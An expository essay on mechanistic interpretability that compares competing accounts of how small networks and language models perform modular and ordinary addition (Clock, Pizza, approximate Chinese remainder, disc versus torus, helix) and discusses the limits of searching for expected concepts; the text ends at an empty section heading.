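# Neural networks that compute familiar functions in unfamiliar ways, and the limits of looking for expected concepts

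## Functions, algorithms and mechanisms

A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, starting from random values and changing them little by little until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the right ones. Developers choose the examples and the measure of success, but not the steps the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of those steps. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a practical standard for understanding them: the understanding should let someone predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other goal such as controlling it.

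Some of the best-understood neural networks compute familiar functions, such as addition. They make good test cases because researchers already know what the network computes and only have to find out how. The steps it uses have often been surprising. Researchers who look for the steps a person would take can miss or mislabel the ones the network uses, and in some cases two incompatible explanations of the same network pass the same test.

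### One sum, several algorithms

In *Vision*, the vision scientist David Marr (1982) used a supermarket cash register to explain the difference between what a device computes and how it computes it. The register computes addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. Facts about this mapping, such as that the order of the two numbers makes no difference, hold in Arabic, Roman and binary notation. How the register adds depends on both the notation and the procedure it uses. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two; binary reverses this. A child who adds on paper and carries digits may be following the same procedure as the register's wires and transistors.

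A *function* is a mapping from inputs to outputs. An *algorithm* is a sequence of steps that computes a function, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

There are at least three ways to compute 36 + 59. Someone who carries adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95. A lookup table for whole numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, and reading 95 from row 36, column 59 requires no arithmetic. A third method estimates that the sum is somewhere from 92 to 100 and separately works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95. This method needs no carrying, and the estimate can be rough because any ten consecutive numbers contain each last digit exactly once. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers these three methods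 as candidates for how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, and reports parallel paths for rough size and last digit.

All of these procedures give the same answers for numbers below 100, so correct answers can't distinguish them, but errors might. The table has no entry for 136 + 59, carrying works for numbers of any length, and a rough estimate that is slightly too far off produces an answer that is wrong by exactly ten. Marr relied on this general kind of evidence in his own field. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the left eye's image with the right eye's. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it, and that a second algorithm for the same function is closer to what the brain does.

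A *mechanism* is the algorithm that a particular network runs, together with where in the network each step happens. Marr treated the physical device as a separate level, only loosely coupled to the algorithm. But *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. In practice, a claim about how a network adds nearly always comes with a claim about which parts do the adding.

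Anyone who has a network's weights can always write out every multiplication and addition that leads from "36 + 59" to "95". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this trace the "straightforward explanation" and points out that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. But the trace is typically too long and unilluminating to be a good explanation. More generally, *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) argues that engineers and scientists look for patterns of organisation that produce the same result in machines made of different parts, because without such patterns they could explain a machine's behaviour only by simulating the whole of it. To get beyond the trace, an investigator needs a *decomposition*, a way of splitting the computation into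 intermediate quantities and the steps that link them. The carried 1 and the rough size of the sum are examples of such quantities.

### The parts of a network

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. Without the nonlinear functions, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer. A network of this kind is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The values its units produce for a given input are their *activations*.

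A layer with 500 units produces 500 activations for each input, which mark a point in a 500-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space corresponds to a weighted sum of activations. For example, if two units have activations a and b, the direction (0.6, 0.8) corresponds to 0.6a + 0.8b. A network that adds numbers could store the rough size of their total along this direction, even though neither unit represents it alone. Several directions together span a *subspace*, such as a plane. Some quantities fit a plane better than a line. Last digits, for instance, wrap round from 9 to 0, so it is natural to place them on a circle.

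A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers take some direction or region of activation space to represent. Researchers turned from single units to directions because many units respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that individual units have a special role in the computation where a ReLU acts on each one separately, but that elsewhere they may not, and a feature can lie along any direction.

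Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers, and keeps a separate list of activations for each position in the text. This list is the *residual stream*. It works as a running sum: each component reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Leaving aside some rescaling, for each layer

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output.

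At any depth, the residual stream equals the initial encoding of the tokens plus everything that components have added so far, so researchers can ask what each component contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes three lists of numbers at each position, called a query, a key and a value. The better one position's query matches another position's key, the more of the second position's value the head adds to the stream at the first. An MLP block works on each position separately. If h is the stream at one position, a standard block adds W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ to it, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. W₁ typically maps the stream to a much larger number of units, and W₂ maps the result back to the original size. In a prompt such as "36 + 59 =", the two numbers occupy different positions, so an MLP block can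 combine them only after attention has brought information about both to the same position.

Finally, the model uses the stream at the last position to compute a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable continuation.

### Tools for looking inside

Suppose an investigator suspects that a network adds by carrying. She can run it on thousands of sums, label each by whether the last digits add up to ten or more, and train a small model, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a simple network in which a probe recovers information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. The same can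 easily happen with addition. If a network stores the two last digits as magnitudes, a probe can add them and compare the total with ten, and so predict the carry even if the network doesn't use one.

*Ablation* means deleting a component's contribution, for example by setting its activations to zero, and measuring how much performance drops. It is a causal test but a crude one, because the altered activations may be unlike any that occurred in training, and other components sometimes compensate, making an important component appear dispensable.

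An *interchange intervention* replaces some of a network's activations with those it produced on another input. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the partial sum at some location, and then adds z. To test this, the investigator runs the network on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, but replaces the activations at that location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the location holds x + y, the output should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

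That swap is weak evidence. Each number in the second input is three larger than its counterpart in the first, so a location that held y + z or x + z would also produce 12. With (4, 6, 9) as the second input, the output would be 13 if the location held x + y, 16 if it held y + z and 15 if it held x + z. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. In larger cases, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is how often the swap changes the output as the hypothesised algorithm predicts. When an algorithm and a network respond alike to corresponding interventions, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

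The network may spread the partial sum across many units. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a version of the test for this case, which converts the activations into new coordinates with a reversible function, makes the swap there, and converts the result back. An *alignment map* is the function that converts activations into the variables of the hypothesised algorithm.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour by itself. In the usual procedure described by Sharkey and colleagues, researchers pick a task and examples, represent the network as a graph of components, and use interventions to find the parts that matter. They then check how closely the circuit matches the full network, whether it contains idle parts, and whether anything important lies outside it. The match is usually averaged over the examples, so a circuit that matches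 well on average can still match poorly on a particular input.

### Where first, or what first

Work with these tools follows one of two orders, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". In the first, researchers find a circuit and then try to interpret it. In the second, they propose an algorithm and then look for where in the network its intermediate quantities might be, as Geiger and colleagues did with the partial sum.

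Proposing an algorithm first gives precise predictions, but only about algorithms that somebody has thought of, and Méloux and colleagues report that no systematic method exists for choosing the candidates. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives five hypotheses for how GPT-2 small, an early language model that the researchers had trained to add, does the very easy task of summing three numbers from 1 to 10. A layer might hold the three numbers separately, the sum of one of the three possible pairs along with the remaining number, or the complete total. None of these hypotheses describes a layer that handles rough size and last digit separately.

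Finding the circuit first still relies on human judgment, although it seems to assume less. People choose the task that defines the circuit and have to say what its parts do. Sharkey and colleagues warn that interpreters may project their own understanding onto a network that uses unfamiliar concepts.

*Concept matching* means starting from a quantity a human expects and searching the network for something that corresponds to it. Probing for the carry tests for one such quantity. Searching for a whole algorithm tests for several quantities and how they depend on each other, which is more demanding but still depends on the investigator's expectations. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this kind of work with reverse engineering, in which researchers first take the network apart and then ask what each part is for. The difference matters most when the network relies on a quantity nobody has named.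 Barez and colleagues define a concept so that it need not have a natural human description, and they note that most interpretability research has stayed with concepts people readily understand.

A mechanism is unfamiliar if it was missing from the investigator's list of hypotheses, even if it is simple. Combining a rough size with a last digit takes two sentences to explain, but someone who had thought only of carrying and memorised tables could test both thoroughly and never find it. A table of 10,000 entries is familiar despite its size. An unfamiliar mechanism can also become familiar. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that did modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, by a Fourier method that researchers understood only in retrospect. Anyone who has read about it can now add it to their list.

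### Three separate questions

Whether a function has several algorithms is a mathematical question that can be answered without examining a network. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, used the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. A digital computer can calculate it serially with the fast Fourier transform, while a laser and photographic plates can produce it in parallel.

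Finding out which algorithm a network runs requires studying that particular network. It may run two algorithms at once and combine their results, or use different ones for different inputs. There may even be no short algorithm to find. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* notes that some researchers who model human thought with neural networks have similarly suggested that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation.

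Whether the available evidence can distinguish between algorithms depends on the tests, so a better test can change the answer for the same network. Marr and Poggio had two algorithms for one function and found evidence that favoured one of them, so the existence of alternatives does not make the question unanswerable. A perfect score for one explanation also does not prove that its rivals would have failed. Méloux and colleagues found small networks in which incompatible explanations all scored perfectly, a failure of what they call identifiability. An investigator who had tried only one of those explanations would have had no sign of the problem.

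## Modular addition: four descriptions of the same kind of network

Modular addition takes two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and gives a + b mod p, the remainder when their sum is divided by p. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, p is 12 and 10 + 3 gives 1. Small networks can learn this function perfectly, and it has few possible inputs (only 3,481 pairs for p = 59), so researchers can check a proposed algorithm against the network's output on every pair. Even so, between 2023 and 2025 they published four different descriptions of how such networks compute the answer.

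In all four, the network places numbers on circles. The disagreement is about what happens to the two points afterwards.

### Adding angles: the Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a one-layer transformer that they had trained on modular addition with p = 113. It had four attention heads and 512 MLP units, and it saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*. The network could not have answered unseen pairs from a memorised table, so it must have learned something more general.

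The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues proposed works like a clock face. Choose a whole number k, the *frequency*, and let w = 2πk/p. The network turns a into the pair (cos(wa), sin(wa)), which is a point on a circle at the angle wa. Such a pair is a *Fourier feature*: it represents a number by a sine and a cosine with a fixed period, here p/k. The network does the same for b, and then finds the point at the angle w(a + b) with two identities from school trigonometry:

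cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, the point (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, the point (0, 1). The identities give (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°, or one o'clock. Wrapping round takes no extra step, because 390° and 30° are the same point on the circle. The network then gives each candidate answer c the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and smaller for the others.

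When p is large, one circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. At p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2, because the waves peak together only at the right answer.

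Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for much of this. The weights that turn numbers into activations consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the MLP units to the logits could be reduced to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. The sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%.

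These measurements describe the MLP's inputs and outputs. The Clock also needs a step in between that multiplies cos(wa) by cos(wb), and a ReLU does not multiply. Nanda and colleagues did find that second-degree polynomials in the sines and cosines of a single frequency fit the outputs of 433 of the 512 units well, as expected if the network multiplies. They attributed the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together, but did not trace how the weights carry it out.

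### Averaging points: the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two transformers trained with p = 59. Model B had ordinary attention. Model A had constant attention, so its attention layer passed on only the sum of the two numbers' *embeddings*, the lists of activations that first represent them. Both models answered every pair correctly and arranged their embeddings in circles. But nothing before the MLP in Model A could multiply one number's features by the other's.

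Model A could still use the midpoint between the two points. The sum of two cosines is a product,

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2),

and the sum of two sines is the same except that the last factor is a sine. Halving both gives the midpoint:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint therefore lies at half the required angle, or directly opposite if cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative. Its distance from the centre is the absolute value of that cosine. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. These lines divide the disc into slices, which give *Pizza* its name. The network has to double the midpoint's angle to get the answer.

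For 10 and 3, the average of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07). This point is 0.26 from the centre at an angle of 15°, and doubling gives 30°, which is one o'clock. Other pairs show why the doubling is needed and where it fails:

| Pair | Sum mod 12 | Midpoint's distance from centre | Midpoint's angle | Angle doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 15° | 30° |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 0.26 | 15° | 30° |
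| 6 and 7 | 1 | 0.97 | 195° | 390° = 30° |
| 0 and 6 | 6 | 0 | none | none |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 0 | none | none |

A network can double an angle, roughly, with absolute values alone, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for an MLP: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the midpoint is (x, y), then |x| − |y| approximates the cosine of the doubled angle, scaled by the midpoint's distance from the centre, and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 approximates the sine. For 10 and 3 these come to 0.18 and 0.09, a point at 27°, which is nearer to one o'clock than to any other hour. The logit for c is then approximately

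|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The factor is zero when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. The pairs 0 and 6, 1 and 7, and 2 and 8 have different sums, but their midpoints are all at the centre, so the midpoint on this circle doesn't distinguish them.

When p is odd, no two points on a circle are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and using several frequencies protects against the problem this causes. Model A's main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite on the circle with frequency 3, where the factor is 0.03, but the factor is 0.93 on the circle with frequency 17. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, with the errors concentrated at particular differences between a and b. Accuracy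 was above 90% with three circles.

They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It was 99.37% in Model A and 33.36% in Model B. The Clock formula generally gives different responses for the two inputs, so a score near 100% is evidence against the Clock. Model A's architecture nearly guarantees a high score, because its MLP receives a sum, which responds equally to a change in either term. *Distance irrelevance* runs from 0, where the difference a − b fully determines the logit of the correct answer, to 1, where the difference has no effect on that logit. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

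Zhong and colleagues also isolated each of Model A's three main circles and fitted both formulas to the resulting logits. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that each formula explained 81% of the variance in the other's. That overlap is a property of the formulas (for evenly spread inputs it is 8/π²). The 75% fit is therefore not partial support for the Clock, since the Clock formula would fit a perfect Pizza at least as well.

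The positive evidence for the Clock in Model B was weaker. As the Clock predicts, Model B's gradients were asymmetric and its accuracy on isolated circles did not depend on a − b. But the Clock also predicts that the correct answer always gets the same logit, and on Model B's isolated circles this logit varied with a + b. Zhong and colleagues attributed the variation to an imperfect final step.

They then trained many networks with attention at levels between constant and ordinary. Networks with more attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with wider layers tended to learn the Pizza, with a sharp boundary between the two. They eventually obtained a network with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 that scored clearly as a Pizza. This seemed to be a counterexample to the *universality hypothesis*, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits.

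### How the MLP doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues had relied mainly on running the MLP on all the inputs to establish that it doubles the angle. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the doubling from the weights. They trained 151 transformers with constant attention and p = 59, and studied one in detail.

Most of its 512 MLP units worked mainly at one of four frequencies. Leaving aside the midpoint's distance from the centre, a unit with phase φ has the activation ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)], and its weight to the answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The phase on the output side is twice the phase on the input side, and the units' phases are spread almost evenly round the circle. Adding up the units therefore approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

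∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

Each unit supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in a textbook estimate of an area. The angle doubles because the ReLU cuts off the lower half of each wave, which adds a component at twice the original frequency. The output weights pick out that component, and the others cancel. For the four frequencies in the main network, the sum over units differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. Without running the network on any pair, Yip and colleagues could use its weights to guarantee a relative error of at most 48% to 70%.

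In 100 of the 151 networks, every unit had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. Across those networks, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The account therefore covers most of the networks.

Another of their results bears directly on the Clock. Constant attention forces these networks to add the two embeddings, yet the Clock formula fits their logits better than the Pizza formula does, with 98% of the variance explained against 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker wave, at twice the main frequency, in most of the units. It adds a term to the logits proportional to

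−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

When a and b are opposite points, w(a − b) is 180°, so the first factor, including its minus sign, is +1. The term therefore helps most where the Pizza term vanishes. On the twelve-hour clock, it favours 6 for the pair 0 and 6, and 8 for the pair 1 and 7. Together, the two terms depend much less on a − b than the Pizza term alone, so the logits look like a Clock's.

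Zhong and colleagues had seen circles in Model A that contribute a term of the same form, which they called accompanying pizzas. Removing these circles lowered the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. The team suspected that weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, had shrunk the circles. Yip and colleagues' later result is consistent with this, since they used a weight decay of 0.01, compared with 2 in the earlier models.

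Networks that can only average points produce logits that fit the Clock formula as well as those in the original Clock study. The 95% fit in that study had looked like a direct sign of angle addition, but it does not distinguish adding angles from averaging points.

### Remainders: an approximate Chinese remainder theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked for a single description of Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs. They began with the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number n is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, then a whole number's remainders on division by those factors determine its remainder on division by n.

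When n = 91 = 7 × 13, the sum 45 + 56 mod 91 can be found from remainders on division by 7 and 13. Divided by 7, the two numbers leave remainders of 3 and 0, so their sum leaves 3. Divided by 13, they leave 6 and 4, so their sum leaves 10. The numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17, ..., and those that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36, .... Below 91, only 10 is on both lists, which matches the direct calculation, since 45 + 56 = 101 and 101 mod 91 is 10.

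A network can use a wave to detect a remainder. With n = 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 steps, so it has the same value at 3, 10, 17 and every other number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Such a set is called a *coset*. With a suitable phase and threshold, a unit that follows this wave is active on only one coset.

A prime such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so a wave of frequency 3 repeats every 59/3 ≈ 19.7 steps, and no two numbers from 0 to 58 fall at exactly the same point of its cycle. But 39, 0 and 20 all fall close to its peak. McCracken and colleagues call a set like this an *approximate coset*. It consists of a starting number and the numbers reached from it in steps of d in both directions, where d is the step that moves the wave on by 1/59 of a cycle. For frequency 3, d is 20, because 3 × 20 = 60, one more than 59.

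They model each unit in the first layer as a *simple neuron*. Before the ReLU, it computes

cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n),

where f is its frequency and s and t set its two phases. Its weight to the answer c is proportional to cos(2πf(c − s − t)/n). Such a unit is most active when a is close to s and b is close to t on its wave, and it then raises the logits of answers close to s + t. If s = t, the output phase is twice the input phase, which is the pattern Yip and colleagues found in the weights.

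Each frequency thus favours the answers in one approximate coset, and the right answer is the one that all the frequencies favour. How many frequencies does this take? If a network has m of them, chosen at random, and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, where each frequency contributes at most 1 to a logit. For n = 59, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.3, so four frequencies are enough. For n = 5,900 the same settings require eight. The requirement grows with the logarithm of n, and in experiments over a wide range of n so did the number of frequencies that the networks learned. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings were an exception: they used about n/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues could not say why adding a layer or an embedding brings the number down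 so far.

In MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, the simple-neuron model's fitted waves closely matched what first-layer units computed before the ReLU. In most settings, replacing the units with the waves left accuracy at 100%. Fitting deeper layers of the transformers also required second-order terms in a + b.

This is compatible with the second-degree polynomials in the Clock study, because the two fits are to different quantities. Nanda and colleagues fitted the units' activations after the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to a sum of two first-order waves produces second-order terms even if the units never receive a product.

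The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is loose, because the exact procedure rules out every candidate with a wrong remainder, whereas the network adds up graded scores. *Majority voting* may be the better name, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses it for two-layer networks. The paper also explains that frequencies vary from one network to the next because they compete within each unit during training, and the random starting weights decide which one wins. The Chinese remainder account adds to the Clock and the Pizza by predicting how many frequencies a network needs. But it doesn't specify how the network combines its two inputs, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues still described the two as very different circuits for one abstract algorithm.

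### Disc or torus

Seven months later, an overlapping group dropped that distinction as well. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention use the same algorithm, and that the Clock representation does not arise in practice.

Their argument begins with the simple neuron. Take all the first-layer units with the same frequency and write θ for the angle of a number on their circle. If a unit has the same phase φ for both inputs, what it computes before the ReLU is

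cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ.

For any φ, the unit's value depends on the input only through cos θₐ + cos θ_b and sin θₐ + sin θ_b, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. A table with a row for each pair (a, b) and a column for each unit has *rank* 2, meaning two coordinates per row are enough to reconstruct it. When plotted in those coordinates, the pairs fill out a disc.

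If the two phases vary independently from unit to unit, the rank is 4. The coordinates are then cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b, so the layer keeps both angles in full. Two independent angles describe a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates of a to those of b flattens the torus into the disc.

In a Clock, the pairs would lie on a circle, at the points (cos(θₐ + θ_b), sin(θₐ + θ_b)). No weighted sum of first-order waves can produce these points. The theorem assumes simple neurons, which contain only first-order waves, so it rules out a Clock in this layer. Whether real networks are free of Clocks depends on how well that assumption describes them.

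Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Clock model and a Pizza model published with the 2023 study. For each, they took the units of one frequency and found the directions along which the values before the ReLU varied most. In both models, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the input pairs formed a disc when plotted along them. The published Clock model therefore had a Pizza's representation in the layer where the two were supposed to differ.

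They also trained four kinds of network, 703 of each according to the appendix: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, MLPs that receive the sum of the two embeddings, and MLPs that receive them side by side. For every unit, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. If a unit's two phases are equal, this pair should lie on the line a = b. The pairs were on that line in the summing MLPs, mostly near it in both kinds of transformer, and widely scattered in the side-by-side MLPs, as a torus requires. By a measure of distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart, while each was at least 0.17 from the side-by-side MLPs.

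In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two measures that had separated the Clock from the Pizza in 2023. For one of them, gradient symmetricity, they used all 59³ combinations of inputs and output, where the earlier study had sampled 100. The two kinds of MLP fell at opposite extremes, and transformers with ordinary attention covered a wide range in between. The researchers' explanation is that both measures mainly detect whether a unit's two phases differ.

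This is convincing for distance irrelevance but much less so for gradient symmetricity. On distance irrelevance, the two kinds of transformer overlap heavily. They are 0.21 apart, and each is more than 1 from the side-by-side MLPs. According to the appendix, the transformers are very close to each other on all the measures, but in its table they are 0.775 apart on gradient symmetricity, a difference labeled very strong.

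Part of the 2023 evidence therefore remains unexplained, possibly because a gradient reflects how the logits would respond to small changes in the embeddings, which with ordinary attention also shift the attention weights, whereas the disc shows only where the 3,481 actual pairs land. There is also some direct evidence of multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few first-layer units in the networks with ordinary attention carry a second-order wave in a + b as well as the first-order ones, and they describe attention there as a weak nonlinearity. The model they downloaded was also not the original p = 113 network, in which Nanda and colleagues had found two attention heads that approximately computed second-degree polynomials. The evidence indicates that a pure Clock is absent from the first layer of the networks they examined, but that traces of the Clock's multiplication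 remain.

### What was wrong at each stage

The measurements behind the Clock were sound, but they did not cover the step that distinguishes it from other algorithms. Nanda and colleagues observed Fourier features going into the MLP and the sines and cosines of w(a + b) coming out. Angle addition is the obvious way to get from one to the other, but averaging and doubling also fit their evidence. Their ablations confirmed which frequencies matter but did not separate the two algorithms, because both use the same frequencies.

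Later work confirms that constant attention leads to averaging, but the Pizza account had a problem with its labels. Zhong and colleagues used only two, and they applied "Clock" to circular networks that did not look like Pizzas. The labels also left out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, which the study left for later work.

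The Chinese remainder account describes networks in terms of frequencies and approximate cosets. In those terms, a Clock and a Pizza are the same algorithm, so the account cannot settle whether a network multiplies or averages. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues settled most of that question by looking at the networks in more detail, but their claim that all these networks use the same algorithm returns to a more abstract description. Their own results show that a disc discards information that a torus keeps, so the two count as one algorithm only if we compare just the overall map from a pair of angles to their sum.

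A network can also look unintelligible because the investigator has chosen the wrong coordinates. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, and researchers took this to mean that the algorithm was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the many frequencies to a Fourier transform suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis orders numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

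The two-way choice between Clock and Pizza is still in use, despite the work that undermined it. In November 2026, Sager and colleagues tested whether different training rules lead to different algorithms for addition with p = 31. They found distance irrelevance above 0.97 in every network and concluded that none was a Pizza. Their networks were MLPs that receive the two numbers side by side, the arrangement in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found tori and high distance irrelevance. The scores rule out the Pizza, but a torus would also produce them. The formula Sager and colleagues fitted to their standard network's logits explained only 57% of the variance, but it classified every unseen pair correctly when used on its own.

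## How language models add numbers and count months

The networks in the previous section did a single task, and researchers could check them on every possible input. Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and they use the same weights for everything else they write. Several research groups have nevertheless traced how such models answer sums like 36 + 59 and questions like which month comes six months after August. They found Fourier features in these models too. As before, measurements taken before and after a step may fit several explanations of the step itself.

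### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three openly available models with six to eight billion weights each. It tests them on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Each model treats every number and answer in these sums as one token, so it has to produce the whole answer at once. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%.

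In GPT-J's activations for single numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. They also found a direction along which the activations rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. They therefore described each number a by nine quantities: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The number 36, for example, is at the start of the circle with period 2, a fifth of the way round the circle with period 5, and six tenths of the way round the circle with period 10. With only one period, the numbers would trace a helix, moving along the line as they went round the circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four periods a generalised helix.

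To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activations at that number's position with the helix's reconstruction of the activations for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The reconstruction raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial in the first number with as many terms as the helix. The first nine principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, raised it by 6.13, so the helix did better than a summary of the same size that assumes nothing about waves. But the helix did worse than the principal components when the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0, so numbers in GPT-J evidently have some structure that the helix leaves out.

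A helix for a + b described the activations well at the last position, where the model produces its answer. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to that position. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn the sum into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that all three models use the Clock algorithm, which adds angles.

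That conclusion has the same gap as the one in the original Clock study. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and offer the trigonometric identities only as a hypothesis. The interventions support the helix as a representation and show roughly where the sum appears, but not how the model computes it. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer than in the other two models.

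### A bag of heuristics

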